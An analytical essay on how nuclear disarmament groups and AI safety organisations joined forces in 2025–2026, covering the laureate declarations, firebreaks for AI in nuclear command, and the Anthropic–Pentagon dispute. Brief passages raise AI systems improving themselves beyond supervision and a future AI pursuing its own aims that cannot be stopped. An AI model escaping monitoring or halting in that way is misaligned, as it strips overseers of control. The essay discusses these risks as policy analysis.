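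Holz already worked in both fields. He chairs the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists board that sets the Doomsday Clock, a symbolic measure of how close humanity is to destroying itself. He also founded the university's Existential Risk Laboratory, which studies nuclear war and other threats to humanity's long-term survival. According to Pugwash's *Nobel Laureate Assembly for the Prevention of Nuclear War* (2025), the Bulletin and the Laboratory hosted the meeting with the Outrider Foundation and the Pugwash Conferences, the scientists' movement that grew out of the Russell–Einstein Manifesto. The assembly's website carries the Carnegie Corporation's logo, which suggests that this older funder of nuclear work helped pay for the meeting.

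About 20 laureates and 60 nuclear experts met from 14 to 16 July 2025, mostly behind closed doors. Holz recalled that it was unclear "until the very end" whether there would be a declaration. The text they signed has since gained the support of 129 laureates.

*The Nobel Laureate Assembly Declaration for the Prevention of Nuclear War* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025) is a nuclear declaration with one paragraph on AI. The signatories asked for a continued halt to nuclear test explosions, a successor to New START, talks with China, limits on missile defence and better crisis hotlines. They called for more dialogue between states on the "scientific, legal, and military implications" of AI. They also wanted every nuclear-armed state to ensure "meaningful and enhanced human control" over nuclear command and to allow more time to check whether warnings were reliable.

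The most demanding request in that paragraph is for a "two-person rule", under which at least two people would be involved in any decision to use nuclear weapons. The signatories made this request after noting that humans, like AI, make mistakes. A strict version of the rule would end the American president's sole authority to order a launch, which none of the bills on AI in Congress would change. The rule would change very little, though, if an adviser who happened to be on the call counted as "involved".

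### An AI campaign with a nuclear example

Two months later three AI organisations launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a petition for an international agreement on things AI must never do or be used for. The organisers were the French Center for AI Safety, a think tank called The Future Society and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, announced the petition on 22 September 2025 at the UN's eightieth-anniversary meeting. More than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations had signed by then, according to the campaign's *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025). The campaign now counts over 300 prominent people and over 90 organisations.

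The call asks governments to agree on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026, and leaves the choice of red lines to scientists and diplomats. It does not mention nuclear weapons. In the questions and answers that the Global Call for AI Red Lines published alongside it, the first example of a possible red line is a ban on delegating nuclear launch authority, or critical command decisions, to AI. The organisers add that the United States and China had already agreed on this principle. The organisers may have put the ban first because that agreement was the best available evidence that rivals could accept any red line.

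The campaign's organisers seem to have needed nuclear history as a precedent more than they needed a policy on nuclear weapons. They cite the Non-Proliferation Treaty to show that enemies can agree on binding limits, and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons to show that a treaty is possible without the great powers. They also suggest an inspection body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute drew a similar lesson from nuclear diplomacy in a discussion with two of the organisers, reported in Communications of the ACM. Over the following months, the campaign held six workshops in five countries. The same six dangers came up at each workshop, but AI in nuclear command was not one of them. The closest was "CBRN uplift", meaning AI that helps someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

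The signatories are unbalanced in the same way. Most of the organisations work on AI, and ICAN, IPPNW and Pugwash are not among them. The list includes one peace group, Peace Movement Aotearoa from New Zealand, and Holz's Existential Risk Laboratory. So in the autumn of 2025 the two communities shared several famous supporters but still ran separate campaigns, and each treated the other's subject as a minor item.

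### The road to the Vatican

Gross and Schmidt were back at Lindau on 1 July 2026 with W. E. Moerner, a laureate in chemistry. According to the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings (2026), Gross put the chance of nuclear war at about 2 per cent a year, twice his figure for the end of the twentieth century. At that rate, the chance of avoiding nuclear war for 34 years would be about one half (0.98³⁴), so he spoke of a "half-life" of 34 years for civilisation. The 2 per cent is his own estimate, and the half-life applies to civilisation only if any nuclear war would end it.

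Moerner said that AI models in war games had almost invariably escalated towards nuclear use. His claim fits Payne's tournament fairly well, but not the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, where models rarely chose nuclear use. The three men also announced that their assembly would meet again at the Vatican two weeks later, this time to discuss AI and nuclear weapons together.

IPPNW and the Chicago assembly had jointly started this second meeting, according to the Peace and Health Blog. Cardinal Silvano Maria Tomasi was the link to the Church. He had spoken at Chicago, and UChicago News described him as an adviser to Pope Leo XIV on nuclear issues. He is also president of the Domus Communis Foundation, which organised the second meeting, according to the Catholic University of America's *Professor Helps Draft Global Declaration on AI and Nuclear Weapons* (2026). Pugwash was an organising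 partner.

In *Nobel laureates call pope's encyclical a 'clarion call'*, Mares lists six co-sponsors of the meeting: IPPNW, the Bulletin, the Existential Risk Laboratory, Harvard Medical School, the University of Notre Dame and the Catholic University of America. She does not give amounts. The Future of Life Institute, which paid for much of the earlier joint work, is not on her list. Universities, the Church and the older nuclear groups seem to have contributed more to this meeting than the big AI safety donors did.

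More than 200 people came to Castel Gandolfo, the popes' summer residence outside Rome, from 14 to 16 July. Aleteia's *Nobel laureates call for end of AI-assisted nuclear arms race* (2026) counts 30 laureates and laureate organisations and 20 leading figures in AI. *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (Clarke, 2026) reports that experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind took part. Two of the AI specialists were Kim Stachenfeld, a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind, and Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI (Djinis, *The pope, AI and nuclear war*).

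The nuclear side was equally well represented. APLN (2026), a network of security specialists from Asia and the Pacific, lists ICAN's Melissa Parke and three nuclear policy researchers among its members who attended. A member of the Russian Academy of Sciences also attended. All the heads of government who took part, including Santos of Colombia and Romano Prodi of Italy, had left office, so no one present could commit a nuclear-armed state to anything.

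### The part played by the encyclical

Pope Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, a letter setting out Catholic teaching that Clarke dates to 15 May 2026, calls for a worldwide effort to regulate AI so that it protects human dignity and serves a just peace. The Pope urged governments, civil society and AI developers not to leave the main decisions to a technological elite. He criticised nuclear deterrence and the new arms race in the fifth chapter, which James Muller, a cardiologist who co-founded IPPNW, called "a giant step forward".

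The letter was useful to the organisers because it dealt with both subjects and came from someone outside both communities. The disarmament groups already had an ally in the Vatican, one of the first states to join the TPNW, and AI researchers now had their own reason to attend. The declaration took its subtitle from "unarmed and disarming peace", a phrase Leo had used repeatedly. The delegates also extended his language of disarmament from nuclear weapons to AI, writing that "we must disarm the next arms race".

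The Catholic University of America describes the meeting as inspired by the encyclical. The encyclical probably influenced the meeting's tone and theme, but the plan to hold it probably already existed. Two months is a short time to arrange a conference for 200 people, and Tomasi had been working with the Chicago group for at least a year.

Religion Watch's *On/File* (2026) reports that Schmidt wanted the Vatican as host because he reckoned that he might reach a million people and the Pope two billion. He also doubted that anyone else could have gathered such a mixed group. Charles Camosy, a moral theologian who has attended meetings at Anthropic's headquarters with other Christian academics, told Djinis that the Pope was perhaps the only person with enough credibility. Baldassare Reina, the Pope's vicar for Rome and one of five cardinals who addressed the conference, said that decisions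 on war and peace must stay under "full, responsible, and meaningful human control".

### What changed between Chicago and Rome

Working groups prepared the declaration at Castel Gandolfo. ANU's *Professor Toni Erskine speaks at Global Nobel Laureates Assembly* (2026) describes one that covered international institutions, AI regulation and the prospects for talks between the United States, Russia and China. The organisers had settled the central idea beforehand. In their preparatory papers, from which Clarke quotes, they had already warned of "an equally dangerous AI race" alongside the nuclear one, in a sentence that appears word for word in the final text. This may help explain how 200 people from very different backgrounds agreed in three days, when 80 people with much more in common had barely managed to agree in Chicago.

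The participants adopted the declaration, and the laureates who were present signed it at Rome's city hall on 16 July. *AI for peace* (Diaz-Maurin, 2026) reports that over a dozen laureates signed there. The companies' staff had joined the discussions, but their attendance did not bind their employers.

The table compares the Chicago declaration with the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), the full text from Rome.

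| Subject | Chicago, July 2025 | Rome, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI in nuclear command | "Meaningful and enhanced human control" | A treaty against "reckless integration"; no automated system to make the final launch decision |
| Safeguards on the decision | More time; at least two people | More time; a move away from launch on warning |
| AI in general | Dialogue between states | Liability for developers; a limit on automated self-improvement; the means for a coordinated slowdown |
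| Nuclear deterrence | Fear has helped to preserve "some stability" | Lasting security cannot rest on fear |
| Abolition | The long-term goal | Negotiations within an agreed time limit; support for the TPNW's norms |
| Testing, missile defence, weapons in space | Specific requests on each | No mention |

Both communities moved the text toward their own positions. In Chicago, the signatories had called the NPT the cornerstone of nuclear diplomacy and left out the TPNW. In Rome, the signatories named both treaties and demanded a timetable for eliminating nuclear weapons. IPPNW's press release that day opened with abolition and quoted the demand for a timetable. It mentioned AI as an added danger but did not mention slowing AI down.

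The AI safety side secured two requests unrelated to nuclear command. The first concerns *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems research and build better AI systems, which then do the same, and progress might become too fast for anyone to supervise. The signatories said that no organisation should start this process in a fully automated form, and no government should allow it, "without the means to monitor, and if needed, to halt such systems". They also asked governments and companies to "enable coordinated slowdown of frontier AI development", meaning work on the most advanced models. Former presidents, doctors and landmine campaigners thereby endorsed ideas that had mostly circulated among AI specialists.

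Both requests are milder than they first appear. A company could satisfy the first by keeping one person in its research process, since the system would then not be "fully automated", or by saying that its monitoring was good enough, since the declaration names no one to check. The second is for verification and evaluations that would make a slowdown possible, but it sets no date or speed for the slowdown. People inside the companies could accept the Rome wording, which is milder than the Future of Life Institute's demand in March 2023 that every laboratory immediately stop training its most powerful models for at least six months.

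The Rome Declaration left out some of Chicago's more specific requests, including the two-person rule and the halt to test explosions. A broad group finds it easier to agree on principles than on a list of treaties, and the nuclear experts were no longer the only participants. The declaration's title reflects some of the same shift. Independent Catholic News' *Nobel Laureates sign Rome Declaration on Nuclear Weapons and AI* gives a long version of the title that includes "Autonomous Weapons" and "New Digital Protocols", but the declaration has no section on either.

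The drafters may have disagreed over one phrase. The copy of the declaration posted by the Bulletin includes a call for nuclear states to strengthen "strategic stability", a term from deterrence theory for a situation in which no nuclear power gains by striking first. The Elders' copy, *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), omits the phrase. The Bulletin's copy is probably the earlier draft, because it misspells the name of the encyclical. An abolitionist would have had good reason to object to the phrase, because strategic stability assumes that both sides keep their weapons.

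### "Reckless integration"

The signatories say that an automated system should never make the final decision to launch nuclear weapons. They then call for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into the systems that command, control and launch these weapons, so that "meaningful human control is maintained".

A "dead hand" that fired by itself would break the rule on the final decision, whatever "reckless" means, but nearly every other case depends on how that word is defined. A treaty against reckless integration implies that some integration is acceptable, and the declaration gives no test for deciding which. Kimball, who would let AI help with early warning but keep it away from targeting, could support the sentence as written. So could IPPNW, which regards any AI in nuclear command as reckless, and a Pentagon official, on the grounds that the Pentagon tests its software carefully.

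In criminal law, being reckless usually means knowing about a serious risk and going ahead without good reason, so a prosecutor has to show what the accused knew. By that standard, a government that sincerely believed its warning software was safe might not count as reckless, even if the software was bad. Other governments would also have to judge what it knew and believed without seeing the software.

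The second half of the sentence offers a better standard because it states the purpose of the ban. If a planning tool left the president with only one account of the attack and no time to question it, a lawyer could argue that meaningful human control had been lost and that the integration was therefore forbidden. But "meaningful human control" is also undefined. Pugwash's *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War* reports that how to understand and define it was a recurrent theme of the meeting.

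A stricter word than "reckless" would have lost them support. States have used automation in early warning for decades, so a treaty against all integration would require them to remove equipment that works. Negotiators often start with a loose term and define it later in an annex, and "reckless" can be defended as such a placeholder, but the public may mistake it for the finished rule. Mares, reporting from Rome, opened her article by saying that the laureates wanted a global treaty "banning artificial intelligence from nuclear launch systems", which is much closer to IPPNW's position than to the words the laureates signed.

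### How the organisers built the coalition

A few people made many of the connections between the two communities. Santos took part in all four efforts. He signed the Elders letter, sat on Chicago's organising committee, signed the Red Lines call and signed again in Rome. Gross, Schmidt, Holz, Tomasi and Karen Hallberg, the physicist who runs Pugwash, had roles in both Chicago and Rome. Ressa launched the Red Lines call and then spoke at the Rome ceremony. Individuals who trusted one another brought in their institutions, and none of the four texts required negotiations between two large memberships.

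Nobel laureates gave the two communities neutral ground. Each community could send laureates of its own, since IPPNW, Pugwash and ICAN have all won the peace prize and Hinton received the physics prize in 2024, but most other laureates belonged to neither. The Chicago organisers described the laureates as "a stand-in for the world's collective conscience". Holz's explanation was more modest. He thought nuclear specialists had become somewhat insular, and that a laureate would not be afraid to tell one of them, "I don't understand what you're saying."

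The laureates' signatures do more to attract attention than to settle technical questions. Schmidt won his prize for discovering that the expansion of the universe is accelerating, which does not qualify him to judge warning software, and a government can acknowledge the laureates' concern without acting on it. In Chicago, where nuclear experts outnumbered laureates three to one, the text was more specific.

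The organisers chose dates and places linked to the history of nuclear weapons. Both assemblies ended on 16 July, the anniversary of the first atomic explosion, the Trinity test of 1945. The Chicago meeting took place at the university where Enrico Fermi's team had produced the first self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction. Both declarations close with an appeal from the Russell–Einstein Manifesto, "remember your humanity, and forget the rest". The nuclear groups were drawing on their own history, while the AI researchers used it to argue that they were in the position of the physicists of 1945, who had built something dangerous and still had time to speak up. The Rome signatories wrote that the world had once had a chance to avoid living in fear of nuclear weapons, that "We failed", and that AI presented a similar danger.

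A conference at an AI company or in a nuclear-armed capital would have looked like an endorsement of whoever was paying. The Vatican avoided this problem because it builds no AI and has no nuclear weapons. Leaders of several faiths also took part. In Rome Reports' *Nobel Prize winners sign the Rome Declaration*, Andrea Ciucci of the Pontifical Academy for Life compared the signing to the biblical story of Nehemiah, who had the people of Jerusalem rebuild the city's walls together. Djinis asked why a pope was leading this discussion and not the world's governments.

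### After the signing

Thirteen days later, on 29 July 2026, more than 1,300 AI developers and company leaders published their own appeal, "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that they "could be close to automating AI research", and that AI might then advance faster than anyone could understand or control. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately setting the pace of automated AI research. Clarke, who reported the statement in the Arms Control Association's magazine, called the request vague.

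The developers' statement closely resembles the Rome Declaration's passages on AI. Both groups feared automated self-improvement, and both wanted to create the ability to slow down before deciding whether to use it. But nothing Clarke quotes from the developers' statement concerns nuclear weapons, and there is no evidence that the Rome Declaration prompted it. Camosy had noticed that leading AI companies were calling for a slowdown while the Pope was speaking out, and described this as "correlation rather than proof of causation". The companies had their own reasons to worry about a technology they were building. If the developers had come to want a slowdown independently, the nuclear groups had endorsed a demand that was already gaining support, and had received no comparable help from the AI industry with their own.

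The organisers of the Rome assembly have mostly worked on publicity. They invited the public to sign the declaration on a website, the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Sign the Rome Declaration on AI & Nuclear Weapons*. The Domus Communis Foundation set up a programme of "Global Ambassadors" to promote the encyclical. One of the first is Maryann Cusimano Love, a political scientist who chaired a drafting group in Rome. She advises the Vatican's mission to the UN in talks on autonomous weapons and both nuclear treaties, so she could take the declaration's wording into those negotiations.

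From 25 to 27 October the Community of Sant'Egidio, a Catholic lay movement, held its annual peace meeting in Assisi under the title "Unarmed and Disarming Peace". *From Nuclear Weapons to Artificial Intelligence, a New Test of Humanity's Restraint* (Asagiri, 2026) describes one forum on nuclear disarmament, where ICAN's Susi Snyder spoke beside a survivor of Hiroshima, and another on technology. At the technology forum, the Italian AI researcher Tiziana Catarci warned that an operator may formally approve a machine's recommendation without understanding it or being able to challenge it. The Rome text had left this point open, but Catarci was talking about weapons in general, and the nuclear campaigners had their own forum.

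Nikita Gryazin, a fellow at the European Leadership Network, a security policy group, wrote on 27 July that the declaration was a useful starting point. He thought its value would depend on whether governments turned the principles into rules and developers made the relevant systems transparent. The website and the ambassadors can do neither of these things. The treaty the laureates asked for still needs a government willing to propose it.

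## Do the partners want the same thing?

Everyone who signed in Rome agreed that no machine should make the final decision to launch a nuclear weapon. Beyond that they want fairly different things, which is easy to miss because the declaration lists each group's demands one after another. The arms control specialists want barriers inside the command systems and more time for leaders to think. The disarmament groups want to get rid of the weapons, while AI safety organisations also want to restrain AI development far outside the nuclear field. The partners also disagree about whether to trust the companies that build the AI.

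### Is a human in the loop enough?

Hardly anyone in these coalitions thinks human control over launch decisions is enough. Kimball told the assembly near Rome that the principle was necessary but "clearly insufficient". ICAN's Melissa Parke had made the same point in her 2023 article, which The Geneva Observer also published as *Preventing AI Nuclear Armageddon*. They worry about a person who has the authority to decide but is looking at bad information.

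Peter Rautenbach had ties to both communities, as he was a fellow of the Cambridge Existential Risk Initiative in 2022 and also belongs to the Canadian branch of Pugwash. In *On Integrating Artificial Intelligence With Nuclear Control* (2022), he argued that a machine-learning program can fail while appearing to work normally, so people may not notice that its information is wrong. Graduate students in California had trained one to beat Atari video games consistently, but it failed when they added one or two random pixels to the screen. A warning program could receive equally unfamiliar data, because its developers would have to train it largely on simulated attacks.

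The program could also learn its trainers' prejudices. Amazon once built a tool to sort job applications, but it favoured men because most of the successful candidates in its training data were men. Rautenbach thought a warning program might similarly give too much weight to a rival's routine military activity. The president, expecting a balanced assessment, would receive a biased one that looked just as convincing. His examples come from fairly old systems, but newer ones would also lack real data on nuclear war. In February 2023 he put his conclusion in the title of a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article, *Keeping humans in the loop is not enough to make AI safe*.

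Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025) worried most about software outside the nuclear system. The Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems, and many ordinary sensors and intelligence networks feed into them or could. An analyst might use a chatbot to help write a report on troop movements, and a nuclear planner might rely on the report without knowing a chatbot was involved. If other programs then used the report as input, a small mistake could grow as it passed from one to the next.

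Shanahan knew of no evidence that any state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems, but he thought indirect use was "all but certain". In a March 2026 statement that Kimball quoted, the head of Strategic Command told a House subcommittee that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission. The commander was referring to analysing large amounts of data, the kind of indirect use Shanahan had in mind.

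There is still a good case for the simple rule. Anyone can understand it, most nuclear-armed states have accepted some version of it, and it deals with the worst possibility. Shanahan himself considered automated launch authority well understood and "relatively easy to proscribe". A person with poor information can also hesitate, as Petrov did, whereas an automatic system would fire. The critics accept all of this and want to add to the rule. But SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI–nuclear nexus* (2025) found no shared understanding of even the basic terms, so governments that promise human control may be promising different things.

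An article in War on the Rocks proposed replacing the rule with a safety target. Engineers would estimate the likelihood of an accidental launch for each combination of AI and other equipment, and governments would keep it below an acceptable level. This would allow AI wherever it made an accident less likely. But there have been no accidental launches from which to calculate a rate, and Shanahan says no current model or simulation can capture how the whole system would behave in a real crisis. An official could therefore easily produce a reassuring estimate with little evidence behind it.

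In *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Su and Chernavskikh (2025) preferred red lines for how much and what kind of AI a state may put into nuclear and related systems. The Arms Control Association has been trying to work out what such lines would look like in practice.

### Firebreaks

In the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024), Michael Klare and Xiaodon Liang used "firebreak", the forestry term for a strip of land cleared to stop a fire from spreading, to mean a barrier that would stop a software error from reaching the weapons. The association later used the term to name a project with the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab and the European Leadership Network. The project's work is unusually detailed, and its funding comes from the Carnegie Corporation of New York, a longtime supporter of nuclear policy work, not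 from AI safety donors.

The European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks* called earlier recommendations "tentative and scattershot". The partners planned to bring together scholars of AI and nuclear operations to write a list of specific measures. They would test these in tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an imaginary crisis, and then ask experts on other nuclear-armed states whether the measures would work there too. Klare, Liang and Kimball have already publicly described several possible measures.

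Klare and Liang want no direct connection between the early-warning system and the system that authorises nuclear use. A person would read the output of one and enter it into the other. Kimball wants the two to be physically disconnected. A hacker or a bad software update could then frighten people by showing a false attack on the warning screens, but could not launch a weapon.

The obvious weakness is that an officer with two or three minutes can copy a warning accurately but has little chance of finding out whether it is true, and automation bias makes them likely to believe it. The American system already has people between the sensors and the missiles, so the measure would mainly keep them there while the Pentagon replaces its equipment. The measure is still worthwhile, since a designer looking for speed might otherwise remove them.

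A firebreak of this kind also permits AI in early warning, which Klare and Liang themselves thought premature in 2024 because real data was lacking. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* argues for allowing it because AI could process satellite and radar data faster and leave leaders more time. Copying a message by hand would take only a little of that time.

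Kimball would not let AI choose targets for war plans or for "adaptive targeting", which means changing the targets after a war has begun. The restriction on war plans should be fairly easy to accept, because peacetime planners don't need a machine's speed. The restriction on adaptive targeting is harder to accept, because if the prepared options no longer fit the situation, a president without fast planning software might have to choose between a strike that is too large and none at all. Kimball could answer that a president who cannot quickly get a new strike plan has another reason to wait.

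It is also unclear where target selection begins. A program that finds mobile missile launchers in satellite pictures has not chosen them as targets, but if it finds six and misses ten, the planners will choose from the six it found.

When the Pentagon replaces old command equipment, Klare and Liang want the new equipment to do the same jobs, with the same layers of human oversight and better cybersecurity. They would exclude "extraneous new software functions", because complicated systems fail in ways nobody predicts. A contractor would probably call every new function necessary, and some intrusion-detection tools now use AI. Congress would need someone with enough technical knowledge to judge which functions are necessary.

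Kimball also proposes automatic tripwires that would block any action leading to nuclear use unless a person had approved it. These resemble the codes that already lock the weapons. The military objection is that the system must work when the president wants it to. A tripwire that wrongly blocked a genuine order could leave the country unable to retaliate, and an enemy who knew about it would try to set it off.

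**Reports and audits.** Kimball proposes that nuclear-armed states report regularly to an international group of government experts on how they use AI in nuclear command. In a September editorial for the Arms Control Association, he also proposed independent audits. Publishing the details might show an enemy where to attack, but without them other states would have to take the reports on trust. The Federation of American Scientists notes that countries may have no way to verify human control over one another's weapons. However, most of the other firebreaks would protect a state from its own accidents even if its rivals did not adopt them, so a government could act without waiting for a verifiable treaty.

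None of these barriers would stop the hidden influence Shanahan describes, because it reaches the president through people. He wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. In the European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026), Nikita Gryazin adds that leaders must be able to challenge such an assessment and have the authority and time to disregard it. Labelling a briefing would be easy, but a president with seven minutes would have little time to challenge what it said.

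For this reason, Rautenbach, Kimball and Gryazin all ask for more decision time. They propose moving away from launch on warning or taking missiles off high alert, so that crews would need longer to fire them. Neither measure involves AI, and disarmament groups were asking for both long before anyone proposed a firebreak.

### Abolition or risk reduction?

People who want to abolish nuclear weapons have a reason to be wary of anything that makes the weapons look safe. A government that promises to keep humans in control can present itself as a responsible owner without giving up any warheads. When the United States, Britain and France jointly made this promise at the UN in 2022, they called their paper "Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States". To an abolitionist, the title assumes that a state can possess nuclear weapons responsibly, which is the point in dispute.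 At the 2026 NPT conference, the nuclear-armed states accepted human control but removed commitments to disarmament talks, which fits this suspicion.

Some arms control groups use similar language. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation has written that nuclear powers must ensure "AI is implemented responsibly to make the world safer". IPPNW, by contrast, wants a permanent firewall. The two groups could campaign together against a machine that launches missiles by itself, but they would disagree about a program that filters radar data.

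The European Leadership Network's Gryazin answers that risk reduction is "not an alternative to disarmament". Risk reduction lowers the danger immediately, while disarmament negotiations are blocked. He points out that states can eventually eliminate nuclear stockpiles, whereas AI is a general-purpose technology that armed forces already use for intelligence, planning and cyber operations. Even if disarmament began tomorrow, nuclear weapons and AI would exist side by side for years, and somebody would have to manage both.

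Kimball also criticises deterrence, which he described in Rome as "a scheme for making war less probable by making nuclear war more probable". As a first step, he proposes that the five nuclear-weapon states in the NPT freeze their strategic launchers at present numbers. By his count, the United States and Russia each have fewer than 800, China has about 550, including empty silos, and France and Britain have about 96 between them. An abolitionist might object that the freeze would leave more than 2,000 launchers in place by agreement. Kimball sees it as a way to calm relations enough to begin talks on reductions and on AI.

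History gives some support to his side. In 1987 and 1988 Washington and Moscow agreed to set up risk reduction centres and notify each other of missile launches, and their arsenals shrank enormously over the next two decades. These safety measures evidently did not prevent disarmament, but they may not have caused it either, since better relations between the two governments made both possible.

Whether the partners want the same thing depends on the measure. Taking missiles off alert makes them harder to use, so abolitionists can support it without compromising their aims. Better warning software, by contrast, makes launch on warning look safer and therefore easier to keep. Firebreaks fall in between, because they make an accident less likely but also help the Pentagon defend an expensive new command system that Parke would prefer it not to build.

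Lindsay Rand of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace saw a danger for both camps in very general discussions of AI. Rand (2024) warned in *The Risk of Bringing AI Discussions Into High-Level Nuclear Dialogues* that they might be unproductive, or even weaken the existing consensus on reducing nuclear risks. Diplomats from rival states get few chances to talk about nuclear weapons, and they could easily spend one debating how to define AI. This is a reason to bring a short list of firebreaks to such a meeting rather than a broad declaration.

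### Are AI companies partners or part of the problem?

At the Rome assembly, Jason Pruet of OpenAI joined Kimball on a panel about AI in nuclear weapon systems. Inviting people from the companies is useful because they know how the models fail, and outsiders often cannot test the newest ones without permission. Shanahan wants experts from technology companies to help study the risks to nuclear command, and Gryazin wants developers to allow access for testing and provide systems that people can monitor and halt.

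Some cooperation of this kind already existed. Salem (2026) reports in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* that Anthropic teamed up in August 2025 with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American warheads, on a tool to screen for dangerous nuclear knowledge. In *From nuclear stability to AI safety*, Jones urges nuclear specialists to engage with proposals from companies as well as governments and campaigners, though he concedes that most of these efforts are voluntary and disconnected.

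Oliver Meier of the European Leadership Network reached a harsher conclusion on 8 June 2026, five weeks before the Rome assembly, in a commentary for the network titled *Want to prevent nuclear war caused by AI? Count the private sector out* (2026). He was responding to Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, whom Pope Leo had invited to reply publicly to his encyclical on 25 May.

Meier compared Olah with the Manhattan Project physicists who had warned politicians about the bomb, some of whom suffered greatly for it. He thought Olah had wasted a similar opportunity. Olah had said that companies face incentives such as money and ambition that sometimes "conflict with doing the right thing", and that people outside those incentives must insist on it. He called the unequal distribution of AI's benefits an unsolved problem of a kind the Church had historically refused to let the world ignore.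 But he said nothing about war, which the Pope had written about at length. Meier concluded that governments would have to impose any meaningful rules.

The criticism is somewhat unfair to Olah, who had seven minutes to answer a 42,000-word text. His remark about incentives also comes close to Meier's conclusion, because a company that admits it cannot fully trust itself gives outsiders a reason to regulate it. But Meier is right that Olah proposed no safeguards.

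Citing Meier's commentary, Kimball said in Rome that the men who lead these companies have a moral duty to help but "cannot be counted on". Two months later he wrote that governments should act with help from AI developers. The two statements are compatible, since a government can use a company's knowledge without relying on its promises. Events that spring had shown that such promises might achieve little.

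### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic was the first big AI company to agree to work on classified American military networks, in late 2024, and it later signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. It would not let the military use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the Pentagon wanted to use them for "all lawful purposes". Neither limit mentioned nuclear weapons, though letting Claude launch nuclear missiles by itself would presumably have broken the first.

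A hypothetical nuclear attack nonetheless came up in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon's showdown with Anthropic* (2026) reports that, at a meeting in January 2026, the Pentagon's technology chief asked whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down a ballistic missile heading for the United States. A defence official claimed that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had replied, in effect, that the Pentagon could call and they would work it out. Anthropic called this account "patently false" and said it had agreed to Claude's use in missile defence.

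Whichever account is correct, the dispute was about defending against missiles, not launching them. A senior official told reporters that the Pentagon still required a human in the loop for every decision to use nuclear weapons and was not considering a change. Paul Dean of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which works to reduce nuclear dangers, thought this left out the harder question of how far AI would influence the human's decision.

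The Pentagon gave Anthropic until the afternoon of 27 February to drop its limits. Officials had suggested they might use the Defense Production Act, an emergency law, to force the company to hand over its technology, though legal experts disagreed about whether they could. Amodei refused. *Pentagon Labels AI Company Supply Chain Risk* (Liang, 2026) reports that President Trump ordered the whole government to stop using Anthropic's products within six months. Defence Secretary Hegseth accused the company of trying to seize a veto over military operations, and on 4 March the Pentagon formally designated it a supply chain risk.

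So Anthropic kept its limits, but they did not bind the Pentagon, which had another supplier within hours, when OpenAI announced its own agreement late on 27 February. Chatham House's *Anthropic's feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) treats this as normal when a buyer dislikes a contract. Duffy writes in *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* that OpenAI claimed to have secured all the safety terms Anthropic had wanted and more. She also notes that American and Israeli forces began bombing Iran with the help of Anthropic's tools hours after Hegseth had denounced the company.

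The government was impatient, but it also had a substantive argument. Jeremy Lewin, an undersecretary of state quoted in *Anthropic and the DoW*, argued that only elected and appointed leaders must control technology embedded in the armed forces. The Pentagon could not trust a system that a private company might switch off at any time. This argument is particularly strong for nuclear weapons. Few campaigners would want the survival of a human check on nuclear war to depend on an unelected executive.

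Lewin's principle does not explain why the Pentagon had to blacklist Anthropic when it could have let the contract lapse. Anthropic sued, calling the designation "unprecedented and unlawful", and on 26 March a judge in California granted it a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that did not settle the case, as Liang reports. Another problem with Lewin's reasoning is that it would make a supplier untrustworthy for being able to enforce a limit on military use.

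The Takshashila Institution's *The Non-Proliferation Trap* (2026) argues that AI companies helped bring this on themselves, because Anthropic and others had spent years comparing advanced AI with nuclear weapons. A month earlier, Amodei had likened the export of American AI chips to China to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". If AI is that powerful, a democratic government has a much better claim to control it than a company. The comparison that helped AI safety organisations work with nuclear groups was awkward for a company trying to keep a limit of its own.

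The nuclear groups seem to have said little about the dispute. The Arms Control Association's magazine published a short factual report by Liang that took no side. Meier credited Anthropic with refusing to "bend the knee", but noted that it had supported the war against Iran. He also suspected that Olah had kept quiet about war because the company wanted the Pentagon's business back. Americans for Responsible Innovation did object to the designation, but not on disarmament grounds. In *Pentagon Designates Anthropic a Supply-Chain Risk*, Rocco warned on its behalf that the decision could stifle American innovators.

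Their reticence is understandable, because Anthropic was defending two limits on a product it wanted to keep selling to the Pentagon, and it had no quarrel with nuclear deterrence. *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures* (Rosen, 2026) blamed the dispute on a lack of governance. Lewin and Meier, who would agree on little else, both thought that public authorities should set the rules. The senators who wrote bills on military AI that spring reached the same conclusion.

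### A badly used tool or an AI out of control?

Most nuclear specialists describe AI as a faulty tool that people trust too much. Many people in AI safety also fear a future system that pursues its own aims and can't be stopped. The two groups can sign the same statement about nuclear launches, but their fears lead to different demands.

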